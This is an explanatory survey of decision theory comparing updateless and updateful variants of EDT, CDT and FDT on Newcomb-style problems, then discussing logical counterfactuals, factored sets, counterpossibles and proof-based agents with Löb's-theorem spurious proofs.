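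This gives two choices. An agent can evaluate her options by conditioning, by intervening in a physical graph, or by intervening in a logical-causal one. She can also be updateful, selecting D and conditioning on what she has observed (Obs), or updateless, selecting D̃ without conditioning on it. The six combinations are:

| Theory | Maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
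| EDT | E[U given D, Obs] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U given do(D), Obs], physical graph | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(D), Obs], logical-causal graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given D̃] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(D̃)], physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E[U given do(D̃)], logical-causal graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

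In transparent Newcomb, agents following any of the three updateless theories take one box, and those following any of the three updateful theories take two. An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 because she is updateless, not because of logical dependence. An updateless CDT agent leaves it too, because the predictor's method responds to her decision rule even in the physical graph. Logical dependence does matter in the twin dilemma, where an updateless CDT agent still defects. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so updatelessness has no effect there.

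Updateful FDT appears to be new. MacDermott and colleagues suggest getting its graph by reversing the arrow from D̃ to D, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. They find it somewhat similar to Spohn's account, in which an arrow runs from act to prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to give different answers only in problems that many philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT, like EDT, needs only records of similar agents, and updateless CDT needs only a randomised trial that assigns rules instead of acts. Nobody has described an experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. If MacDermott and colleagues are right, representing the decision rule and declining to update explain most of FDT's results in problems where observations depend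 on the decision, and intervening on the rule adds little.

### Policies that still update

Selecting a policy doesn't by itself make an agent updateless. If she conditions on having seen a full box, the best policy is still to take both boxes when she sees a full box.

Everitt and colleagues' work on agents who act repeatedly illustrates this. At each step the agent has a history h of past acts and observations. She takes an act a, observes e, and receives the utility u(e). The authors define two versions of EDT. In the action version, the value of an act is

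V(h, a) = the sum over all e of P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with her policy from there. In the policy version, P(e | h, a) becomes P(e | h, a, later policy), so the agent also treats her planned future acts as evidence about what she will observe next.

The two versions can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for and remove the parasite that makes people fonder of cats. She may later meet a kitten, and she plans not to pet it because petting it would be a sign of infection. Under the policy version, she counts this plan as evidence that she is healthy, so she skips the doctor. Under the action version, she doesn't count it as evidence until she meets a kitten, so she sees the doctor.

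Both versions condition on the history h, so both kinds of agent take two boxes once they have looked inside. Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT has only one version, because intervening on a later act gives no evidence about an earlier observation. This result is compatible with MacDermott and colleagues' distinction between CDT and updateless CDT, because the interventions differ. Everitt and colleagues' agent intervenes on each act that her policy prescribes, whereas an updateless CDT agent intervenes on the rule itself, which the predictor has examined.

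### Predicting a rule instead of an act

In transparent Newcomb, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*. Some versions leave out this condition and have her fill the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box. An agent can make any prediction false by taking both boxes when the large one is full and only one when it is empty. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, she fills the large box and the agent takes both. If she expects the agent to take two, she leaves the large box empty and the agent takes one. No predictor can be 99% accurate about this agent, so the description of the problem contradicts itself.

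The opposite policy, taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty, causes a different problem. Either prediction would come true, so the agent's policy doesn't determine which one the predictor makes.

If the prediction depends on the act, and the act depends on seeing the result of the prediction, the arrows in the graph form a cycle. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the resulting contradiction by forbidding policies that falsify the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues instead recommend always modelling accurate predictions as depending on the decision rule. A forecast of how the agent would respond to one particular observation is then about part of her rule. The graph has no cycle under this approach, whatever probabilities one assigns to predictions given each rule and to acts given each observation.

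### XOR blackmail

Not updating also protects an agent from a kind of extortion that works on EDT agents. In XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from an earlier paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

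- the house has no termites, and the agent would pay on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and the agent would not pay on receiving it

In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". The letter explains all this, and the predictor never makes a mistake. The agent receives such a letter.

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. If she pays, the letter implies that she has no termites, so she expects to lose $1,000. If she refuses, it implies that she has them, so she expects to lose $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because she would still pay if she knew her own desires. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

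An FDT agent's graph has these arrows:

Output on receiving the letter → Prediction → Letter

Termites → Letter

Output on receiving the letter → Act → Payoff

Termites → Payoff

The letter also determines whether this output controls her act. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If her output is "pay", she receives the letter only when she has no termites, so she loses $1,000 with probability 1 − t and $1,000,000 with probability t. If her output is "refuse", she receives the letter only when she has termites, and loses $1,000,000 with probability t. The expected losses are

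- pay: $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t)
- refuse: $1,000,000 × t

A disposition to pay therefore costs $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, or $900 if t is 10%, and never prevents an infestation. The agent's output determines whether the letter arrives when there are termites or when there are none, but it doesn't affect whether there are termites, so the FDT agent refuses to pay.

An updateless EDT agent also refuses, because her rule for answering letters gives no evidence about termites. MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to disagree with EDT in this problem, but whether it does depends on the order of the steps. If the agent updates on the letter and then sets her output, setting it doesn't change the probability of termites, and she refuses. If she sets her output first and then conditions on the letter, "pay" again implies that she has no termites, and she pays. Updateful FDT recommends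 two boxes in transparent Newcomb only with this second order.

In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer has a program that will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would also hurt the blackmailer, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running. An FDT agent compares the result of paying, which is always receiving the threat and losing $1,000, with the result of refusing, which is receiving the threat and losing $1,000,000 only when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment.

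If the probability of that mistake is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so she refuses. She does this even with the threat in front of her, when she knows that the mistake has happened and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. She would pay if the probability were above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares say she pays at 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 at the lower figure.)

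### Counterfactual mugging over a logical fact

Counterfactual mugging becomes harder if a logical fact replaces the coin. Suppose the predictor uses the product of 678 and 987, which the inspector of the two calculators knew to be either 669186 or 669168. If it is 669186, the predictor asks her for $100. If it is 669168, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided she would have handed over the $100 in the other case. Before multiplying, the inspector gives each number a probability of 0.5, so a plan to pay is worth

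0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Then she multiplies and gets 669186. The case in which she would have gained $10,000 is now a contradiction, and the predictor is asking her for $100.

The version of FDT in *Operationalizing FDT* doesn't pay. The product isn't downstream of the agent's output, so the intervention doesn't make her forget it. Her refusal to update on observations doesn't make her pay either, because she learned the product by reasoning. If she had read it off a calculator, it would be an observation under the essay's rules, and she would keep her probability at 0.5 and pay. To pay in both cases, she would also have to be updateless about logic, and the essay suggests only that she might be, to some extent.

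UDT seems to reject updating entirely. As Yudkowsky describes it, a UDT agent never changes her weighting of possible worlds, even for worlds she knows to be inconsistent, such as one where the third decimal digit of π is 3. She would therefore pay. But she has to assign the weights from some starting point. The moment before the toss is the obvious choice for a coin, but the choice is harder for a product because the weights depend on how much arithmetic she has already done. If the inspector had started by noticing that 8 × 7 ends in 6, she would have been certain of 669186 from the outset, and a plan to pay would have been worth −$100. If she goes back to a state in which she had done no arithmetic, she can't calculate that the plan is worth $4,950.

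## Where the arrows between logical facts come from

In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a product, the inspector's choice depends partly on whether the product is downstream of her output. Her output is a fixed logical fact, as the product is, but to apply functional decision theory (FDT) she must suppose that her output is different and let certain other facts change with it. She therefore needs a way to find out which facts change, even though it seems obvious that the product doesn't, since nothing she decides about $100 could change what 678 × 987 is.

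Pearl showed how to find the arrows between physical causes and their effects. One method is to experiment, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the sprinkler runs and checking whether the pavement gets wet. Another is to look for patterns in observations. A flat battery and an empty fuel tank are unrelated until someone learns that the car won't start, and then evidence against one is evidence for the other. This pattern suggests that the arrows run from the battery and the tank to the car.

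Neither method carries over easily to logical facts. Nobody can randomize a computation's output, and every run gives the same answer, so there is no variation to observe. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what she needs to know.

### The missing operator

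Ideally, FDT would not need a graph at all. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator, "true", that revises the agent's probabilities to describe a situation in which a given logical sentence holds. They illustrate it with two conjectures that were both open when they wrote. P(Riemann | true(not twin primes)) would be the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if only finitely many pairs of primes differed by 2. The rule for choosing would then be

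FDT*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a)).

Ordinary conditioning doesn't work as a definition of the operator, because it is undefined for statements with probability zero. Probabilities that obey all the usual laws give zero to any statement that contradicts arithmetic, so an agent with such probabilities could condition only on the output her procedure actually has. Before the inspector multiplies, she can condition on the product being 669168 and conclude that both screens will show that number. Once she has multiplied, that statement has probability zero and she can no longer condition on it.

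An agent who is still deliberating gives each output some probability, so she can condition on any of them. The results may still mislead her, as they did in the cosmic ray problem. Suppose she gives "two boxes" a probability of 1%, mainly because she sometimes makes mistakes when she is tired. Conditioning on "two boxes" then makes it likely that she is tired, but her tiredness has nothing to do with the merits of taking two boxes. The "true" operator is meant to leave out such inferences. FDT still relies on a graph because nobody has defined an operator that does this.

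### Computations with parents

In the networks for the calculators, for Andy and for the smoker, every computation node is a root, with no arrows leading into it. Some early readers of timeless decision theory complained that this was a trivial use of Pearl's method. They had expected networks in which computations depend on other computations, so that an intervention could cut the arrows into a node in the middle. A root has no incoming arrows to cut, so the theory's advice depends entirely on the arrows leading out of it, which people have drawn by hand.

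A program whose output depends on another calculation shows what is missing. Suppose it presses a left-hand button if a certain distant digit of π is even and a right-hand button if the digit is odd. Separately, a charity receives $1,000 if the digit is even. One possible graph is

Digit → Output

Digit → Charity

and another is

Output → Digit → Charity.

Both graphs imply that the program presses left exactly when the charity gets its money. If we set the output to "left", the charity's chances stay the same in the first graph, but the donation becomes certain in the second. The first is surely right, because π doesn't depend on the program. But a realistic agent's procedure contains thousands of smaller calculations, some of which other people have also done for their own reasons, and the direction of the arrows will often be less obvious.

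### Reading arrows from probabilities

*Operationalizing FDT* starts from the intuition that some logical facts bring about others. For example, a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases, 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. A fact about particular numbers, such as 27 − 25 = 2, seems to help make this general fact true, and not the other way round. The essay suggests that conditional independence could define this kind of causation, just as it helps to identify ordinary causation.

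Newcomb's problem can serve as a test. Suppose an agent who hasn't finished deliberating gives "one box" a probability of 0.9, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about either output. There are four cases:

| Case | Output | Predictor | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One box | Right | One box | 0.891 |
| 2 | One box | Wrong | Two boxes | 0.009 |
| 3 | Two boxes | Right | Two boxes | 0.099 |
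| 4 | Two boxes | Wrong | One box | 0.001 |

The output is "one box" with probability 0.9 whether the predictor is right or wrong, so output and accuracy are independent. The prediction depends on accuracy, since it is "one box" with probability 0.9 if she is right and 0.1 if she is wrong. Once the prediction is known, output and accuracy become dependent, just as the battery and the tank do once we know the car won't start. The arrows therefore run from output and accuracy to the prediction.

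In the smoking lesion problem, the same test can give the opposite result. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, 99% of people with it smoke, and 99% of people without it don't. Whether someone is an exception to this pattern is then independent of whether they have the lesion but not of whether they smoke, which suggests an arrow from the lesion to the act. If this approach works, FDT's different treatment of predictors and lesions could be based on probabilities and not just on intuition.

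But the probabilities don't always settle an arrow's direction. If the agent gives "one box" a probability of exactly 0.5, accuracy is independent of both the prediction and the output, so an arrow from prediction to output fits the probabilities as well as one from output to prediction. If the predictor is never wrong, output and prediction always match, and their joint probabilities don't favour either direction. The same ambiguity arises in longer networks. A → B → C, C → B → A and A ← B → C all imply only that A and C are independent given B. The three graphs imply different effects of interventions, which are what the agent wants to know.

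The essay gives two replies. The first is that causation has no content that matters beyond the independence rules. The second is that real causal graphs are so rich that if X doesn't cause Y, some other variable will probably reveal this, as the predictor's accuracy does in the table above. The second reply is plausible for physical systems, which are full of small independent disturbances, but less convincing for logical facts, many of which follow from one another without exception.

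### Factored sets

Exceptionless relations are also a problem for Pearl's method, and *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) offers an alternative. Pearl's method starts from a list of variables that somebody has already chosen, and that list may be wrong, for example if a doctor has misidentified a symptom. One could instead start from a set of possible cases and consider every variable that can be defined on it, but many of these variables are functions of one another. The basic versions of Pearl's method cannot infer an order among such variables without experiments.

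Garrabrant treats a variable as a way of dividing the cases into groups. A factorisation is a collection of variables, each with at least two groups, such that picking one group from each variable always leaves exactly one case. A set of four cases has four factorisations. One consists of a single variable that puts each case in its own group. Each of the other three consists of two of the three ways to divide the cases into two pairs.

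In the table for Newcomb's problem, those three divisions are the output (cases 1 and 2 versus 3 and 4), the predictor's accuracy (1 and 3 versus 2 and 4) and the prediction (1 and 4 versus 2 and 3). Any two of them determine the third. Garrabrant requires the factors to be independent, and with the probabilities in the table, output and accuracy are the only independent pair.

A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. The output's history contains only the output, and the prediction's history contains both the output and the accuracy, so the output comes before the prediction even though the predictor finishes her work before the agent chooses. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant proves that a conditional version of orthogonality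 holds exactly when the variables are conditionally independent under every probability distribution on the factored set.

This could help with predictors, because they work with coarse descriptions. The physical act of taking a box involves many details, such as which hand the agent uses, but the predictor needs only "one box" or "two boxes". This coarse description is a function of the detailed act, so an ordinary graph would naturally have an arrow from the act to the description. The description would then come too late to influence the boxes. A theory that can handle such functions might put the description before the act.

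This is still a hope, since Garrabrant lists agents who are part of the world they reason about as an application for future work. The results cover only finite sets, and even a set of 12 cases has more than 13 million factorisations. The method also requires uncertainty about the facts it orders. If the agent is certain that she will take one box, only the first two cases in the table remain. The output is the same in both, and accuracy and prediction divide them in the same way.

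### Forgetting what one knows

An agent who already knows her output, or many other logical facts, therefore has to become less certain again before she can look for independence. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests that she could return to an earlier state of mind or find a way to erase particular arguments. If her probabilities come from a logical inductor, a market that prices each mathematical sentence daily, she could use the prices from a day before she knew the answer. The inspector could go back to the morning when she gave each product a probability of 0.5 and was sure that the two screens would match.

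The inspector is lucky that she learned things in a convenient order. Suppose an agent proves on Monday that a predictor's program is equivalent to her own, and on Tuesday that her own program outputs "one box". She can return to her beliefs from Monday evening, when she knew about the link but not the output. If she had found the proofs in the opposite order, she would never have known about the link without also knowing the output. The essay raises the question of how an agent can forget the value of a logical fact without forgetting how it relates to other facts, but gives no specific answer. The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that early prices are sensible, either.

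In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) bases counterfactuals on forgetting. An agent erases information until more than one consistent case remains, then compares the cases. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the only consistent action for an agent who sees the million is to take the large box alone. If she erases her knowledge that the box is full, two consistent cases remain. Either she sees a full box and takes only that box for $1,000,000, or she sees an empty box and takes both for $1,000. The first case pays more, so she should be the kind of agent who takes only the large box.

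Deciding how much to erase can be harder. In another of Chris_Leong's examples, an agent who takes one box is then offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, but if she takes both, she is offered a choice between nothing and $10 million. If she forgets everything about how she decides, "two boxes" could lead to either nothing or $10 million, so it has no definite value. The proposed solution is to treat all three choices as a single policy. This works, and she should take both boxes and then the $10 million, but she has to notice that the later choices matter before she starts erasing.

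Erasing also changes the question. The agent who sees the million wants to know what to do with it, but the comparison is between people who see different things. Chris_Leong accepts this and broadens the concern from the person who sees the million to whoever is there at the end. Schwarz, who sees no reason to give up $1,000 in plain view, would presumably refuse to broaden it.

A second version of the idea replaces the agent's function with a similar one that has the other output, and makes the same replacement in every linked process. But this assumes we already have a list of the linked processes, and Chris_Leong doesn't specify how similar the two functions must be.

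There may be no single correct set of arrows. In an example that Chris_Leong takes from an earlier essay, two people each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if told that the other will choose A, and also if told that the other will make the same choice. She tells the first person that the second will choose A, and tells the second that the first will make the same choice. Both statements are true, but the first person treats the other's choice as fixed, while the second treats it as varying with their own. Chris_Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are mainly about what a person knows. If so, the right arrows depend partly on which true description of the world an agent has heard, and the agent can't discover them by studying the world alone.

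### Shared steps in proofs

*Operationalizing FDT* has another proposal that doesn't require forgetting. In information theory, two strings of symbols are related if the shortest program that prints both is shorter than the shortest programs for each put together. By analogy, two logical facts A and B are dependent if

length of shortest proof of (A and B) < length of shortest proof of A + length of shortest proof of B.

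Suppose a proof that 678 × 987 = 669186 takes 30 lines, and a proof that 678 × 987 + 1 = 669187 takes 31. The second proof contains the first, so proving both takes about 31 lines instead of 61. Someone who already knows both answers can still make this comparison. Since agents rarely have proofs about one another, the essay would extend the measure to heuristic arguments, which make a claim likely without proving it.

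A reader commented below the essay that this measure can't represent negative dependence. Suppose a rival's program always presses whichever button the agent doesn't, and each of them has a 50% chance of pressing left. The probability that both press left is 0, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. Proofs have no equivalent, because one can always prove two facts together by writing one proof after the other, so the joint proof never needs to be much longer than the two separate proofs combined.

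One could partly get round this by comparing "she presses left" with "he presses right". If both are true, their proofs will share most of their steps. But the agent also wants to know what her rival would do if she pressed right, and if her program in fact outputs "left", there is no proof that it outputs "right" to use in the comparison. The measure can show that two outputs are connected, but not what would happen to one if the other were different. It is also symmetrical, so the direction of an arrow would have to come from comparing three or more facts, as it did with probabilities.

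In practice, the essay recommends starting with an intuitive guess at the graph, checking whether the facts are independent where the graph implies they should be, and revising it if they aren't. If the agent knows too much, she can rewind her beliefs or compare arguments. The author acknowledges that a proper theory wouldn't need the guess, and says they would want to check whether the graphs from comparing arguments match their intuitions.

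### Testing for a link

Engineers often have to show that two programs do the same thing, and they do it without a theory of logical causation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an online reply to critics of FDT, builds a decision theory on this practice. An agent first works out what causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend. She then looks for processes in the world that are equivalent to her own decision process, and departs from CDT only if she can gain by using such an equivalence.

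Two functions f and g are equivalent in this sense if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹.

We get the output of g by translating its input into the terms f uses, applying f, and translating the answer back. MacAskill's foreign calculator, which shows −7336 where an ordinary one shows 7336, is equivalent to the ordinary one because φ only has to change the sign of the output. The relabelling may cover only part of what the two processes do. For example, two negotiators might respond to low offers in the same way and have nothing else in common.

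The agent can look for such links by comparing source code, feeding both processes many inputs to try to make them disagree, or checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. If she assigns probability p to a link, she assumes that the other process follows her choice with probability p and otherwise behaves as CDT supposes. The calculation is the same as with a gating variable. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box if the predictor simulates her. She takes both if it looks only for a gene, because the gene doesn't change with her decision, as it would have to for her to establish a link.

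This proposal is the most practical, and it explains why nobody should worry about a match between their brain and the American economy, since no one has found a usable relabelling. But tests can establish only that two processes agree on the inputs someone has tried. The agent then assumes that if her function had a different output, the equivalent function would too, which is the assumption that needed justifying. The essay also acknowledges that some problems defeat the method. For example, the agent will always do badly if a predictor rewards her for choosing the option that her method ranks second.

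### Supposing the impossible

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*. On David Lewis's account, "If A were true, B would be true" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the counterfactual false, so it is trivially true. The account therefore counts as true both "If 678 × 987 were 669168, the screens would show 669168" and "If 678 × 987 were 669168, the screens would show a picture of a duck."

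That would be disastrous for FDT. Suppose an agent's procedure can't output "two boxes". If she supposed that it did, she would have to give each of the four possible payoffs in Newcomb's problem a probability of 1. The expected payoff of "two boxes" would then be the sum of all four, $2,002,000, which is more than anyone could win.

Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion from the way mathematicians reason. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. Anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes would imply that the closed box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

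*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, tries to use this by suggesting that the agent discard every supposition from which 0 = 1 follows, so that only the output FDT really recommends is left. Its author doubts that this will work. A basic obstacle is that whatever the procedure outputs would pass the test, good or bad, and the agent would have nothing left to compare it with.

Many philosophers reject Lewis's view of counterpossibles. One alternative adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them all by similarity to ours. A world in which 678 × 987 is 669168 and the calculators still work would then be closer than one in which the screens also show ducks. This allows some counterpossibles to be true and others false, as FDT requires. But the agent needs a basis for the ranking. If she ranks a world where the prediction changes with her output as closer than one where it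 doesn't, she has already assumed the arrow she was trying to derive.

Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley proposed a more explicit method in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017) to explain how a mathematical fact can make a difference to the physical world. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years, and biologists have suggested that this helps them because 13 is prime. A predator with a two-year cycle would meet every generation of a 12-year cicada but only every second generation of a 13-year one. Baron and colleagues consider what would happen if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. They hold as much of the rest of mathematics fixed as they can without creating a contradiction, and keep the correspondence between numbers and years. The change then carries over to the cicadas, which would lose the advantage of a 13-year cycle.

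This is close to what FDT needs, with the agent's output in place of the factors of 13 and a prediction in place of the cicadas. The difficulty is deciding what else to change. If 2 × 6 is 13, then either 6 + 6 is 13 too, or multiplication is no longer repeated addition. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. If the usual rules still apply, one can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 isn't equal to itself. If addition changes only for these two numbers, then adding 1, 6288 and 1047 may still give 7336, so the result depends on how one groups the numbers. The supposition could also mean that "1048" names a different number and arithmetic stays the same.

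For a decision procedure, the choice of what to suppose different affects the agent's winnings. Suppose her program goes through a million steps and the predictor reaches the same answer by a shortcut, as Gauss did with his sum. If she supposes that only the last step of her program goes differently, the predictor's calculation may not contain that step, in which case the prediction stays the same. If she supposes that an earlier, shared step goes differently, the prediction changes, but so may many of her other decisions and the answers to unrelated problems. To get FDT's usual advice, she has to suppose that the output changes along with every reliable way of working it out, while almost everything else stays the same. Baron and colleagues' method allows that choice but doesn't require it.

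Kocurek applies this debate to FDT in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Kocurek prefers CDT but argues that counterpossibles are a solvable problem for FDT, and favours an account on which they involve a change in the meaning of words. People accept that if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets, because they use "planet" in a broader sense, without imagining anything different about Pluto. To evaluate a counterpossible, one looks for pairs of a reinterpretation and a way the world might be that make its first half true, and checks whether its second half is also true.

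The account also helps with another of Schwarz's objections, that an agent who supposes a false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the output is false. Her probabilities would then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. In reply, Kocurek distinguishes the agent's own "and" and "not" from those of the theorist who describes her. She may give probability 1 to a sentence that she would express as "A and not A". The theorist can treat that sentence as one more item with a probability, and the probabilities of all such items can still add up correctly.

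This makes the calculation of expected utility legitimate, but it doesn't determine which numbers the agent should put into it. Kocurek acknowledges that vastly many reinterpretations are possible and that context determines which are reasonable. Perhaps no graph or similarity ranking suits every problem, and Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn by trial and error which ones yield the most utility in typical cases. Such training might well produce agents who take one box. It would be weaker evidence about logical dependence, because two graphs that lead to the same acts in every training problem would earn the same rewards, even if they led to different acts in a new one.

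### Ways to need less

An agent may not have to suppose anything impossible. If a slip of paper has 7 written on it, "if 7 were even" is an impossible supposition, but "if the number on the slip were even" isn't, because the slip could have had an 8 on it. Kocurek points out that "if my decision procedure output two boxes" can be read in both ways. It can refer to the particular function the agent uses, whose output couldn't be different, or to whatever function she would have been using, whose output could. Schwarz similarly suggests that she could suppose she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes.

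Most people don't know exactly how they make decisions, so the second reading suits them better. Kocurek argues that this reading still recommends taking one box, smoking in the lesion problem and staying in Damascus. An agent needs the first reading only if she is certain that she would be using the same function whatever it recommended. Few people have this certainty, but an artificial agent that has read its own source code could.

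Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar idea because the prediction stays the same when an agent imagines swapping her function for another. The second reading avoids this problem if she imagines having had the other function all along, since the predictor would then have examined a different agent. But it works less well where nobody has examined her. Suppose her twin's makers arrived at the same procedure independently, like the aliens who built their own calculator. If she had used a different function, her twin would still have used the original one, so she has no reason to cooperate. She is now imagining a different make-up, and she defects for the same reason as Salamon's agent who sets her make-up.

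Yudkowsky and Soares defend the impossible supposition by narrowing it to how predictions of the agent would differ if her procedure had another output. This defence is reasonable for exact copies and careful simulations. It helps less with a predictor who uses a rough model, or a relative who thinks in a similar way. These cases also fall within the narrower question, and they are the ones in which an agent most needs an answer. Critics reply that there is no fact about what one function would output if a slightly different function had an impossible output.

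MacDermott and colleagues would avoid the question by using updateless evidential decision theory, which conditions on the agent's decision rule instead of intervening on it. This requires no arrows, only the probabilities of outcomes for agents who follow each rule. *Operationalizing FDT* also considers this alternative, but holds that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason. If an agent refuses to burn $10 because burning it wouldn't save her life, a theory that recommends refusing only because of an earlier commitment doesn't capture her reason. The paper's author is unsure whether their own intuitions are evidential or causal.

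Conditioning on a rule also raises the problem of false logical statements again. An agent who has worked out which rule her program follows gives every other rule a probability of zero, so she can't condition on following any of them. She could instead look up how other agents have done with each rule, but she would have to decide which agents are similar enough to her for their results to count.

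## Deriving the consequences of one's own choice by proof

An agent that has its own source code and a program describing the world could try to do without causal arrows, since whatever depends on its choice should follow from the text of the two programs. It can search for proofs of statements such as "if my program outputs *a*, the payoff is *u*", and output the *a* with the best payoff. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call the approach proof-based UDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, because Dai's updateless decision theory also treats the world as a program with the agent's program inside it.

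### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a program that runs the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. In outline:

```
world():
    if agent() = "one box": closed = 1000000
    otherwise:              closed = 0
    if agent() = "one box": return closed
    otherwise:              return closed + 1000
```

This program takes no input, so its output is already fixed, a point that Vladimir Nesov develops in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). The agent nevertheless chooses as if it could affect that output:

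1. Go through every proof up to some maximum length.
2. List each theorem of the form "agent() = *a* implies world() = *u*".
3. Output the *a* from the theorem with the largest *u*.

Suppose agent() is "one box". Then the closed box contains $1,000,000, and the agent leaves the other box behind, so world() is 1,000,000. Similarly, if agent() is "two boxes", world() is 1,000. Both proofs rely only on the fact that a program gives the same output both times it runs, not on how the agent works. The agent finds both theorems and takes one box.

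If the predictor runs a rewritten version of the agent, the same theorems follow as long as one can prove from the axioms that the two versions are equivalent. To draw a graph, someone first has to find every copy and variant of the agent in the world, perhaps written in unfamiliar programming languages. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a proof search needs no separate method for finding them, because proving anything about the payoff already involves identifying them.

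One of the two theorems has a false premise, since the agent doesn't take both boxes. "Two boxes implies a billion dollars" is therefore just as true as "two boxes implies $1,000", but the agent doesn't find a proof of the billion-dollar statement because it would act on that proof. Suppose the agent proved that it wouldn't take both boxes. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines would prove that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars. The agent would then take both, so it would have proved something false from its axioms. If the axioms are sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true, no such proof is short enough for the agent to find.

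This protection disappears when the method evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein's version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and picks the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. Suppose it is applied to a program that always outputs "low", in a world that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". The method can prove from its axioms that this program never outputs "medium", so it can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", the payoff is 3. It may then recommend "medium".

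### Five dollars or ten

An agent can also mislead itself by acting on the wrong kind of proof. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an agent that wants only money and can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to some payoff *x* and taking $10 leads to a smaller payoff *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail.

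The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable", which is itself a statement of arithmetic because one can encode proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is that

if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Peano arithmetic can prove the premise, □P → P, only when it can also prove P, even though anyone who trusts the axioms accepts the premise for every P. The argument uses the sentence L, "if L is provable, then P", which refers to itself like the program that prints its own text.

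1. Suppose L is provable.
2. Then Peano arithmetic can check the proof, so it also proves that L is provable.
3. From L and the provability of L, it proves P.
4. So P is provable, and by the premise □P → P, P holds.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish that if L is provable, then P. This is L itself, so L is provable.
6. By steps 1 to 4 again, P.

Now let P be "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing".

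1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, as an implication with a false premise.
5. Peano arithmetic can follow these steps from the source code, so it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, it proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

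Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking won't help the agent, because the proof is valid and every statement in it is true.

This agent needs a proof to take the $5 but not to take the $10. An agent that treats both options alike and tries short proofs first would take the $10 here. But Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) explains how the error could return by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before paying the $10. The ordinary proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof doesn't have to, so it may be shorter.

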